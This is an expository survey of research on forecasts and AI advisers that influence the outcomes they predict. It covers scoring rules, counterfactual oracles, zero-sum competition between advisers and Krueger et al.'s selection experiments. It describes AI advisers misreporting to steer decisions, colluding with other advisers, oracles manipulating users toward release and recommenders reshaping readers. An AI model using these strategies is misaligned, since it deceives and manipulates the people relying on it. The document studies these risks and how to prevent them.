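They simulated the quadratic score with five possible outcomes to see what errors an ordinary rule produces. Each run used a randomly generated public whose reaction was linear in the forecast. They generated 1,000 publics and dropped 52 because the search for the best report took more than two minutes, leaving 948. The best report was on average 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced, which is roughly the result of overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The median of this distance was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs were above 0.138. The best report was on average 0.152 away from the honest forecast. The errors depended on how suggestible the public was and even more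 on where the honest forecast lay, and they tended to be larger when the honest forecast was far from an even split.

These figures come from random matrices that were not fitted to data on people. The simulated publics are also very suggestible. The straight line fitted to the results implies that in the average run, a change in the forecast could move the actual probabilities by more than half as much. Few real forecasts have that much influence. The simulation also assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how the public will react, and the experience of the Mexican bank's regulators suggests that this is a lot to assume.

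### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

Another approach keeps the ordinary scoring rule but changes how the forecaster learns from it. Two terms contribute to the score: an accuracy term that pushes the forecast toward the outcome's actual probability, and a second term that pushes that probability toward certainty. A training program can leave out the second term by treating the probability as fixed when calculating how to adjust the forecast. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because it stops the calculation from tracing the forecast's effect on the world. Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on the bank-run paper, analysed the method in a blog post.

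Adjusting the forecast this way is retraining applied to a single number. Each adjustment moves the forecast toward f(p), the probability that the current forecast produces. The adjustments can stop strictly between 0% and 100% only where the forecast equals f(p), so a stopping point in that range is an honest forecast.

In the bank example, the outcome depends on where training starts. When the announced chance of a run is between 10% and 60%, the actual chance is lower, so training lowers the forecast. Between 60% and 90%, the actual chance is higher, so training raises it. A forecaster that starts at 59% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%. The honest forecast of 60% is unstable because a one-point change in the forecast near 60% changes the actual chance by more than one point, so any small deviation grows.

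Plain supervised learning already has a built-in stop-gradient, because it only moves the forecast toward what happened. Treutlein and Hudson point out several ways to undo this, some of them easy to overlook. A program that tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well optimizes the whole score, including the effect of the forecast's influence. The same happens with a program that learns to estimate each possible forecast's score and picks the highest, or with an outer loop such as a search over training settings.

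A prediction market can do something similar without any special training. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if every trader is small relative to the market, its forecast ends up close to an honest one, because no trader gains much by moving the price to influence the event.

The 1954 argument showed that honest forecasts exist but not how to find them. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who randomizes can learn calibrated forecasts from observed outcomes without knowing how people react, even if they react abruptly. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, about as fast as when nobody reacts.

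The drawback of the stop-gradient is that nobody chooses which honest forecast the system gives. Treutlein and Hudson see this as partly an advantage, because a system that isn't selecting among futures isn't selecting for the wrong thing. That is reassuring if all or most of the possible honest forecasts are harmless. For the bank, however, a two-point difference at the start of training can decide whether depositors panic. Training may also fail to settle, and even a system trained with the right incentive may pursue something else on questions unlike those it trained on. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence.

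### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, found a way to put almost any question into that category. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely capable and some possible answer would manipulate its users into releasing it.

The counterfactual oracle takes a question with a measurable answer, such as what a company's share price will be in three months. After it answers, a random draw decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally the draw triggers an erasure, in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system instead stores it until the real outcome is known, then uses a proper scoring rule to reward the oracle.

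The oracle is paid only when nobody reads its answer, so it earns nothing by manipulating readers. An unread answer can't change the share price, so the usual guarantee of a proper scoring rule applies again, and the best answer is the expected price given that nobody reads the forecast. The oracle doesn't know in advance which answers the draw will erase, so it gives the same answer either way.

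Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a company whose forecast was published made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. A fixed-point forecast for that company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, where actual profits always came out 30% above the forecast.

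So the user gets an accurate forecast for a world in which it was never published. This is often what people need from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts is useful for that. But an investor who wants to know next quarter's profit needs a forecast that includes the effects of publishing it.

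The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets one training example for every hundred questions, and the person who asked that question gets no answer. The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome even when nobody has seen the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment without seeing the forecast. Users also mustn't put an erased question to a second oracle. If the first oracle's training includes such cases, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast, so erasure no longer protects against forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

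*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. Users then never lose an answer, but the forecast is only as good as the system's model of a world without that forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on how such systems might generalize, accepts that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but argues that their safety depends on which counterfactual the designers use, how the model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact. It also argues that the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than certain others that nobody yet knows how to build.

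### Audits and repeated outcomes

A newspaper could also investigate its forecaster and impose a fine for misreporting. Chan (2022) added such audits to the model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In this model, the chance of getting caught grows with the distance between the forecast and the probability the event would have had without the forecast's influence.

Fines alone, however large, don't restore honesty under a strictly proper rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the public moves a quarter of the way toward any forecast. With the quadratic rule and no audits, the forecaster does best by saying 80%. If the chance of getting caught is the square of the misstatement, a fine of 1, in the units of the squared loss, lowers the best forecast to 73.3%, and a fine of 10 lowers it to 70.5%. No fine lowers it all the way to 70%, because the expected fine for a small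 enough exaggeration is always less than the gain from steering, which is also why the lender exaggerated.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster, who faces the audit, a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy. The only part of the reward that then depends on the forecast is the fine, and reporting the true probability minimizes the fine.

To do this, the auditor must in effect know the same probability the newspaper is paying the forecaster to find. A fixed salary also gives the forecaster no reason to work at finding it. Chan adds that it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. Another problem arises when the public reacts against forecasts, as when supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win stay home. In Chan's model of that case, announcing a 90% chance of victory lowers the chance to 64.4%. The salaried forecaster still does best by announcing 90%, because the audit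 compares the forecast with the probability before anyone heard it.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, replace the auditor with repeated observations. Their idea is to charge the forecaster for the error (q − p)² and leave out the variance q(1 − q), which is the part that rewards certainty. Nobody can observe q, but if n events follow the same forecast and s is the share of them that happened, then

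(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error on average. The subtracted term removes the part of the gap between s and p that is due to chance. An honest forecaster pays zero on average and every other forecaster pays more, whether or not the forecast made the outcome more certain.

The method needs at least two outcomes per forecast, because the formula divides by zero when there is only one. A weather service or a hospital could supply them. The newspaper has only one bank to forecast, and if it pooled several, a run on the first could set off runs on the others, so the outcomes would not be independent, as the formula requires. All three honest forecasts also carry zero penalty, so the forecaster has no incentive under the rule to announce 10% rather than 90%.

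## An adviser whose forecasts decide what is done

The newspaper's forecast affected the bank because depositors acted on it. A single decision-maker who will act on a forecast can instead ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50% leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents the outbreak, and a lower forecast lets the outbreak happen. But a pair of conditional forecasts, "a large outbreak without distancing" and "no large outbreak with distancing", is right whatever the government does.

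This works because the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action, so once that action is fixed, the forecast can't change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which variables affect which, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only if fixing the action blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome. If the forecast frightened people into staying at home whatever the government did, fixing the government's policy would not block that route.

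### Why the adviser prefers the predictable action

The decision-maker takes only one action, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the other actions were right. Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) shows how an adviser can profit from this. In their example, action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action 2 has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes the action with the better forecast, and the adviser earns the logarithmic score on the forecast for that action.

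| Adviser's report | Forecast for action 1 | Forecast for action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | 1 | ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| Runs down action 1 | 20% | 25% | 2 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

By understating action 1's prospects, the adviser earns 0.131 more and halves the decision-maker's chance of a good outcome. Its forecast for action 2 is exactly right, so an audit of its tested forecasts would find nothing wrong, whereas an audit of the newspaper's forecaster would have found slight overconfidence.

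*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example. Patients of a certain type in an intensive care unit have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If an adviser forecasts 90% without the care and 95% with it, the care looks harmful. The unit withholds it, and 90% of the patients die, exactly as forecast. The adviser's average squared loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for honest advice, because each patient's outcome is less uncertain at a death rate of 90% than at 20%.

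Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can remove a single adviser's incentive to misreport when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision-maker wants. With two outcomes, such a rule gives an honest adviser the lowest expected score when the chance of success is 50%, so the adviser would prefer the decision-maker to take an action with a 25% chance over one with a 50% chance. A rule under which an honest adviser's expected score rose steadily with the chance of the good outcome would remove the conflict, but whoever wrote it would have to specify which outcomes are good and, if there were many, how good each one is.

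Learners do not always discover that they can gain by misreporting. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated single advisers learning under a deterministic decision rule. Most learned to report almost honestly, but some starting parameters led advisers to under-report selectively.

One known solution is to choose actions at random. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues have the decision-maker take each action a with some probability π(a) above zero, then divide the adviser's score by π(a). The adviser's expected score is then the sum over all actions of π(a) × score/π(a), so π(a) cancels and the adviser gains nothing by changing it. However, the decision-maker must sometimes take actions that look terrible. In the hospital, that would mean occasionally withholding care at random from patients who need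 it. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this, and points out that making the bad actions very rare would require a great deal of training data.

### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two advisers and pay each one for doing better than the others. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score, p_i is adviser i's forecast for the action taken, and q is the true probability, then adviser i's expected payment is

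S_i = s(p_i, q) − the average of s(p_j, q) over the other advisers

The payments always add up to zero. With two advisers and the quadratic score, each adviser's own score contains the term 1 − 2q(1 − q), which rewards certainty. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

S_1 = 2(q − p_2)² − 2(q − p_1)²

Adviser 1 cannot change p_2, so its best forecast for any action is p_1 = q. If both advisers are honest, both earn zero whichever action the decision-maker takes. An action with a more predictable outcome would raise both scores equally, so neither adviser gains by promoting it.

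The decision-maker also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, they believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose one adviser in Othman and Sandholm's example gives action 1 a 20% chance and the other honestly says 50%. The decision-maker takes action 1, and under the logarithmic score the first adviser loses 0.223 to the second. If both say 20%, the decision-maker takes action 2 and both advisers score zero, but either could have gained 0.223 by telling the truth about action 1. An adviser who exaggerates by claiming a 60% chance for action 2 persuades the decision-maker to take it, but then loses 0.253 to an honest rival.

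Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no adviser could gain by changing only their own, the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. The forecasts for that action are also honest.

The forecasts for other actions may still be wrong, within limits. In the example, both advisers could give action 2 any chance from about 8% to 50%. If one went below 8%, the other could announce slightly more than 50%, persuade the decision-maker to take action 2, and still win on accuracy. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among the acceptable actions. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking a terrible action.

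Under Hudson's uniqueness theorem, any symmetric scoring rule with these guarantees must have this zero-sum form, apart from an optional term that depends only on the other advisers' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional advice are unlikely to arise by accident, so designers have to build them in.

A decision-maker must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks an adviser about restaurants but not about dishes. The adviser can then influence the order by predicting a disappointing meal, so that the diner picks something cheap. The diner could instead list every dish at every restaurant, repeatedly split the list in half, and ask which half leads to the better meal. A thousand dishes take about ten comparisons, and Hudson proved that zero-sum scoring keeps the advice reliable throughout.

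Zero-sum scoring can also help, though less, when there is a single public forecast. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the project, Hudson considers advisers who forecast in turn, with only the first forecast made public. If an honest fixed-point forecast exists, they all settle on one, and none prefers one fixed point to another. For the bank, this would remove the reward for causing a run, but the advisers might still settle on a forecast of 90%.

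### Training with and without a rival

Hudson tested the remedy in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random weights determined the probability of each outcome. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences chose actions at random, with a higher probability of choosing those whose forecast outcomes it preferred.

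The adviser was another neural network, trained on the logarithmic score. Hudson included each forecast's effect on the decision in the training calculation, so the network could learn to improve its score by changing which action the decision-maker took. One version trained with no remedy for this incentive. Another competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. A third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that competed with each other.

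Without the remedy, the adviser became the most accurate of the three on the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. From that point, utility, a measure of how much the decision-maker liked the outcomes, stopped improving. With either form of competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and utility kept rising to a higher level. Hudson explains that manipulation reinforces itself. The worse the forecast for an action, the more the adviser gains by keeping the decision-maker away from it, and the less it gains from correcting a forecast if the correction would make that action more likely.

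A second experiment started with advisers that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two forms of competition with a stop-gradient, which here makes training ignore the forecast's effect on the decision. All three reduced the manipulation. Competition between dropout forecasts worked faster than the stop-gradient and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Competition with an identical copy did about as well as the stop-gradient, as the formula predicts, because an identical copy always has the same score and so shifting the decision toward any action does not change the payment.

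The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, averaged the forecasts or added more advisers. They are still weak evidence for the main theorem, because the simulated decision-maker always chose partly at random, whereas the theorem is valuable because it shows how a deterministic choice can be safe. When the adviser learns by gradient descent, a stop-gradient provides much of the benefit of competition more simply. Competition matters more for a system that searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, since there may be no gradient to stop. Hudson has such systems in mind, and says experiments on current models can reveal only a limited amount about them.

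### Advisers who disagree or collude

The theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Hudson proved that averaging the forecasts also works for two equally informed advisers, if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Suppose instead that one of two advisers knows nothing and says 50% for every action, and that the decision-maker averages their forecasts. If the informed adviser is honest in Othman and Sandholm's example, the averages are 50% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2, so the decision-maker takes action 1 and the informed adviser earns zero. If the informed adviser gives action 1 only 20%, the average for that action drops to 35%. The decision-maker then takes action 2 and the informed adviser earns 0.131, the same amount that lying gained when there was no rival.

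More generally, the formula for S_1 rewards an adviser for steering the decision toward whichever action the rival misjudges most. Private information adds another problem because the decision-maker's choice reveals something about the other advisers' reports. Each adviser therefore does best by forecasting what will happen given that the decision-maker has chosen the action, which can differ from what the adviser believes beforehand. In a longer account, Hudson describes a long search for a rule that handles private information and doubts that one exists.

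Two copies of the same model would have the same information. But each copy must treat the other's report as fixed. If it reasons that both will always say the same thing, it expects to earn zero whatever it says and has no reason to be honest. Hudson considers ensuring that models treat each other's reports as fixed an open problem.

Two advisers cannot raise their total pay by colluding, because that total is always zero. They could agree to understate how well action 1 would turn out without losing any pay, but each could then gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement. The agreement would need enforcement, or both advisers would need another reason to want action 2.

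Advisers have more to gain from coordinating when there are three or more of them. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) studied a competitive scoring rule that is the same as Hudson's up to a constant factor. They proved that if some but not all of the advisers form a coalition, members who disagree can coordinate their reports to earn more in total whatever happens. Suppose one of three advisers thinks an event has a 20% chance and another thinks it has an 80% chance. If both report 50%, their combined payment under Hudson's formula with the quadratic score rises by 0.18 at the third adviser's expense. The decision-maker sees a false consensus and doesn't learn that one adviser thought the event was likely. Chun and Shachter considered forecasts that don't affect decisions, but hiding an 80% forecast could easily change a decision.

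Using exactly two advisers avoids this, because two advisers can't form a coalition that leaves anyone out. Some rules also resist larger coalitions. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found truthful rules under which colluders cannot guarantee themselves a gain, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) extended this to expected gains. Both papers deal with ordinary forecasts. For forecasts that decide an action, Hudson's uniqueness theorem allows only the optional term to change, and it isn't clear that changing it is enough to prevent collusion.

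### Relying on a single adviser

Boeken and colleagues looked for ways to get honest conditional forecasts from one adviser. They first proved an impossibility theorem that covers decision-makers who may respond to forecasts in any way, not only by taking the best-looking action. Othman and Sandholm's adviser lies about the action that nobody takes. In the broader setting, an ordinary proper score can also reward a false forecast for the action the decision-maker takes, for example if accurate forecasts would lead the decision-maker to the less predictable action.

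If the decision-maker does take the action with the highest expected utility, Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by paying the adviser the utility of the outcome plus a small bonus for accuracy. In Othman and Sandholm's example, let the payment be 1 for a good outcome, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared loss). An honest adviser then earns 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 on average, while one who gives action 1 a falsely low forecast earns 0.25 + 0.1625 = 0.4125. The proof requires the largest possible bonus to be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, which is 0.25 here. This limit is cautious, since lying earns more in this example only if the weight on accuracy is above 4.

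The solution is consistent with Othman and Sandholm's theorem because the payment isn't symmetric. It depends on which outcomes the decision-maker wants. Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they want in advance. If they instead report afterwards how satisfied they are, the adviser has a reason to influence that report, by bribery or threats if necessary.

Boeken and colleagues also extended their penalty based on repeated outcomes to conditional forecasts. With this penalty, Othman and Sandholm's adviser would no longer gain by understating the prospects of action 1, but it would not lose either, because the penalty still applies only to the action taken.

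Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing the reward for real-world results. They would train a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, and never adjust or select it according to what happened after people used its forecasts. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, and separate code would use those forecasts to withhold answers likely to cause harm. They argue that a predictor could get a seriously harmful answer past this check only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor if dangerous predictors are initially rare and training does not favour them by accident.

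Hudson is sceptical of building a system that has beliefs but no goals, because any process that selects for a desirable property also selects for agents that imitate it. The proof by Bengio and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it assumes dangerous predictors are rare. They argue for that assumption but have not yet specified an algorithm for preparing the training data.

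## A news recommender whose selection process rewards changing its readers

Bengio and colleagues would never select a predictor by what happened after people used it. A 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows why that kind of selection matters. They took learners that behaved as intended, kept the same measure of success, and added an outer loop that regularly copied the best learners over the worst. Many of the learners then gave up some reward in the current round and gained more in later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an early version of the idea at a 2019 workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

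### Population-based training

Training a neural network depends on settings that the training itself does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a way to search for good settings while training continues:

1. Start several learners in parallel, with different random parameters and settings.
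2. Train each learner in the usual way for a number of steps, called the interval.
3. Measure how well each learner performs, and rank them.
4. Replace each learner in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, including both its parameters and its settings.
5. Change some settings at random, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, and return to step 2.

On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds, the method averaged 106% of human-level performance, compared with 93% from trying the same number of random settings. It also lets engineers rank learners by a measure that ordinary training can't optimize directly, such as a standard score for translation quality.

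In their two simplest experiments, Krueger and colleagues used the same measure for training and for ranking, but the two steps reward different things. An ordinary training step improves the learner's response to the round it has just faced. The ranking also depends on how hard that round was, and the learner's earlier outputs may have made it easier.

In population-based training, the outer loop copies the learners' parameters many times in a single training run, so once a learner steers, its behaviour can spread through the population. Most other searches over settings can favour steering only indirectly, by choosing settings that tend to produce it.

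### Predicting badly now to predict well later

Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods reveal an incentive to steer. A learner in a realistic system might fail to steer only because steering was too hard to discover, so they built two "unit tests" (a programmer's term for small tests of a single property) in which steering is very easy.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is always zero. The second number has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly zero if the learner's prediction for the second number in the previous round was above 0.5.

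Suppose σ² is also 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2, with a loss of 1 on each number. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to its loss on that number, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable, so its total loss falls to 1.25. With the learner that predicts zero as the baseline, the learning term rises from 2 to 2.25 and the steering term is −1.

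Ordinary training has the built-in stop-gradient that Treutlein and Hudson described, so it doesn't account for the effect of one prediction on the next round's numbers. Without an outer loop, the learners almost never steered. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer loop, with a large population, the second prediction often ended up above 0.5. They ranked learners by their loss in the last round of each interval. A learner whose prediction happened to be above 0.5 in the round before had an easier last round, so the outer loop was more likely to copy it.

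### Playing against one's own past

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Here a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

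Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so a myopic learner should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later.

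The basic learner had one parameter, which set its probability of defecting, and trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely after it earns a high reward. This learner passed on its own, but with population-based training, the learners often cooperated. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select.

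Surprisingly, learners cooperated even when the outer loop selected among them after every round. This should not happen if the outer loop encourages cooperation only by judging learners over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation tends to accompany a high reward even though it lowers the reward for the current round.

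An example adapted from theirs shows how this protects cooperation. Five learners always cooperate and earn 0, and the outer loop selects among them after every round. One learner switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. The copy also earns 1/2 in its first round, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector now earns −1/2. One round later both defectors earn −1/2, and the outer loop starts to replace them with cooperators.

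Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. To test the longer period, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over an interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round, so judging learners over a longer period can reveal the incentive without any copying.

For the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps the average reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. They gave future rewards no weight and had the learner pick its action at random in one round out of ten. In three of the five plotted runs, the learner failed the test, cooperating in 80–90% of rounds.

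If a learner's previous move were equally likely to be either action, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last move, so it mostly sees defection earn −1/2, the reward for defecting twice in a row, and cooperation earn 0, the reward for cooperating twice in a row. When a mostly cooperative learner does defect, it at first earns 1/2, which may raise the average for defecting enough to make it switch. Repeated defections then earn −1/2 each and lower that average, so the learner returns to cooperating. In the failing runs, both averages stayed near −0.07, which by the reward table corresponds to cooperating in about 86% of rounds.

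Myopia is less fragile than three failures in five runs suggests. Ten of 30 runs failed, all with an artificial start. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and set the first round to follow a cooperative move. Without this start, the learner always ended up defecting. Still, when they extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, some learners again kept cooperating. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. This matters for safety methods that rely on myopia, such as *MONA* (2025). In its experiments with language-model agents, multi-step cheating also returned when the agents' approval signal depended on outcomes.

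*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the study's authors, proposes training a language model myopically on the prisoner's dilemma to see whether it cooperates anyway. The post contains no results, and any results would be hard to interpret. A model might cooperate because it imitates people in its training data. A model with dangerous aims might recognise the test and defect, since its training data probably includes the original paper.

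### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. One reader visits in each round. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the reader's type and estimates how likely that reader is to click on each type of article. It picks the top article at random, using those estimates as the probabilities. The reader clicks on an article according to their interests, and the recommender trains on the result.

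The top article changes the readers of that type in two ways:

- Their interest in its subject rises by 0.003. The program then rescales all their interests, so interest in other subjects falls slightly. This stands for the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after seeing it before.
- Their loyalty to the site changes by 0.03 times their interest in the article. The chance that the next visitor is of a given type is proportional to e raised to the power of that type's loyalty.

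Small changes in loyalty add up. If a type of reader makes 100 visits and has an interest of 0.5 in the top article each time, its loyalty rises by 1.5. Its chance of visiting, relative to that of a type whose loyalty has not changed, is then about 4.5 times what it was. Types that visit often also have more chances to gain loyalty. After a few hundred rounds, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type.

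Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender changes its readers' interests and the mix of people who visit the site. The collapse therefore doesn't show that selection causes steering. The researchers wanted to know whether selection makes these changes faster or larger.

The experiment used 20 recommenders, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial readers. In one condition, an outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten rounds and replaced the worst with copies of the best. The loop never changed the recommenders' settings, so any difference between the conditions came from the copying alone. The comparison covered 20 trials, using the same random seeds with and without the loop.

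Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further from where they had started, and it made the mix of visitors change faster.

Recommenders that learn faster might change readers faster simply because they choose more appealing articles. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the selected recommenders had caused more change in both readers' interests and the mix of readers, but below 60% they had caused less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive, which would fit the distinction between revealed and pursued incentives. But the threshold is hard to interpret. A more uniform audience is easier to predict, so high accuracy may partly result from the shift in readers as well as from the recommender's strength.

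The overall pattern held for other settings of the simulation when all reader types were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that rapid changes in interests force a recommender to relearn its task, so the outer loop has little to gain from those changes. They call the simulated site an extremely crude representation of reality. The simulation makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be on a real site.

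### Losing the readers who are hard to predict

A recommender can make its audience more uniform by driving away the readers it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. People who join later find a community of similar readers and may leave too if they don't fit in. Krueger and colleagues describe this as a second way to create a filter bubble, a group whose members become more alike and less like everyone else. The more familiar way is to keep showing each person more of what they already like.

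These departures raise accuracy because it is an average over the people who remain. When half of the casual viewers left the invented video site, accuracy rose. But with one prediction per viewer per day, the number of correct daily predictions would have fallen from 72.5 to 60, so a company that tracked this total instead of the average would have seen a decline.

Most companies lose money when users leave. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) accounts for this by modeling a recommender that gains engagement but risks losing a user with every poor recommendation. Such a recommender has an incentive to keep users who are hard to predict, although one trained for long-term engagement may gain by changing their tastes instead. The departures on the simulated news site are therefore most relevant where a team judges its model by average accuracy and doesn't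 track who has left.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which prevents a learner from benefiting from the changes it causes. Several learners rotate through the same number of copies of the environment, switching after every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the next learner to arrive gets the extra point in the following round. Since the outer loop ranks learners against one another, helping a rival also makes a learner less likely to be copied. If there are more learners than rounds between selections, no learner returns to the same environment copy before the next selection.

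In both unit tests, swapping reduced steering to nearly the level without an outer loop, except when the population was small and selection was frequent. Ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run, even with the artificial start.

On the news site, swapping recommenders between sites had no significant effect on the extra drift, even though, with 20 recommenders and ten rounds between selections, none returned to a site before the next selection. Without selection, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this case because the sites' audiences become less alike over time, and a recommender that suits one audience may not suit the next. This explains the slower learning, but not why the extra drift continued. Selection may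 have soon filled the sites with near-copies of a few recommenders, so that each took over an audience that a similar recommender had shaped.

### Selection in real companies

Many companies choose recommenders by A/B testing. In a typical test, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes it, the company randomly assigns each user to one of two algorithms and compares the results. Each algorithm keeps its own users, which is the opposite of context swapping, so an algorithm that makes its users easier to predict or please improves its own results.

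The two algorithms often train on data from both groups, so each learns from the other's users. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, and found it in a large test on a global recommender system. Even with shared data, each algorithm serves only its own users, so one that changes them still keeps much of the benefit. Brennan and colleagues studied designs that reduce the bias, for example by keeping the two groups' training data separate. These designs measure more accurately how an algorithm would perform alone, but they also make the test more like the separate copies of the news site, where an algorithm gained by steering its users.

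Moving users between algorithms every day would hide a recommender's steering, but it would also hide long-term benefits that the company needs to measure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that YouTube can observe real user satisfaction only through signals that take days or weeks to arrive.

Wang and colleagues describe an outer loop that now runs largely without engineers. Language-model agents propose changes to YouTube's recommender, including changes to the reward it trains on. A second agent chooses candidates for live tests and uses the results to decide which to pursue. Engineers review the results at the end. In one case, the system tuned four settings of the reward in two weeks using live results alone. Engineers had spent several months looking for values that improved both the sitewide measure and the measure for the part of the site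 under test. The system's values raised these measures by 0.05% and 0.21%, respectively.

Unlike the outer loop on the simulated news site, this one selects code and settings instead of copying parameters directly, and its targets include long-term engagement as well as accuracy. But it runs on the order of a hundred experiments a week, while engineers run one to ten, and in the unit tests a larger pool of candidates made steering more likely. Wang and colleagues do not measure whether the winning versions served viewers better or changed what viewers wanted.

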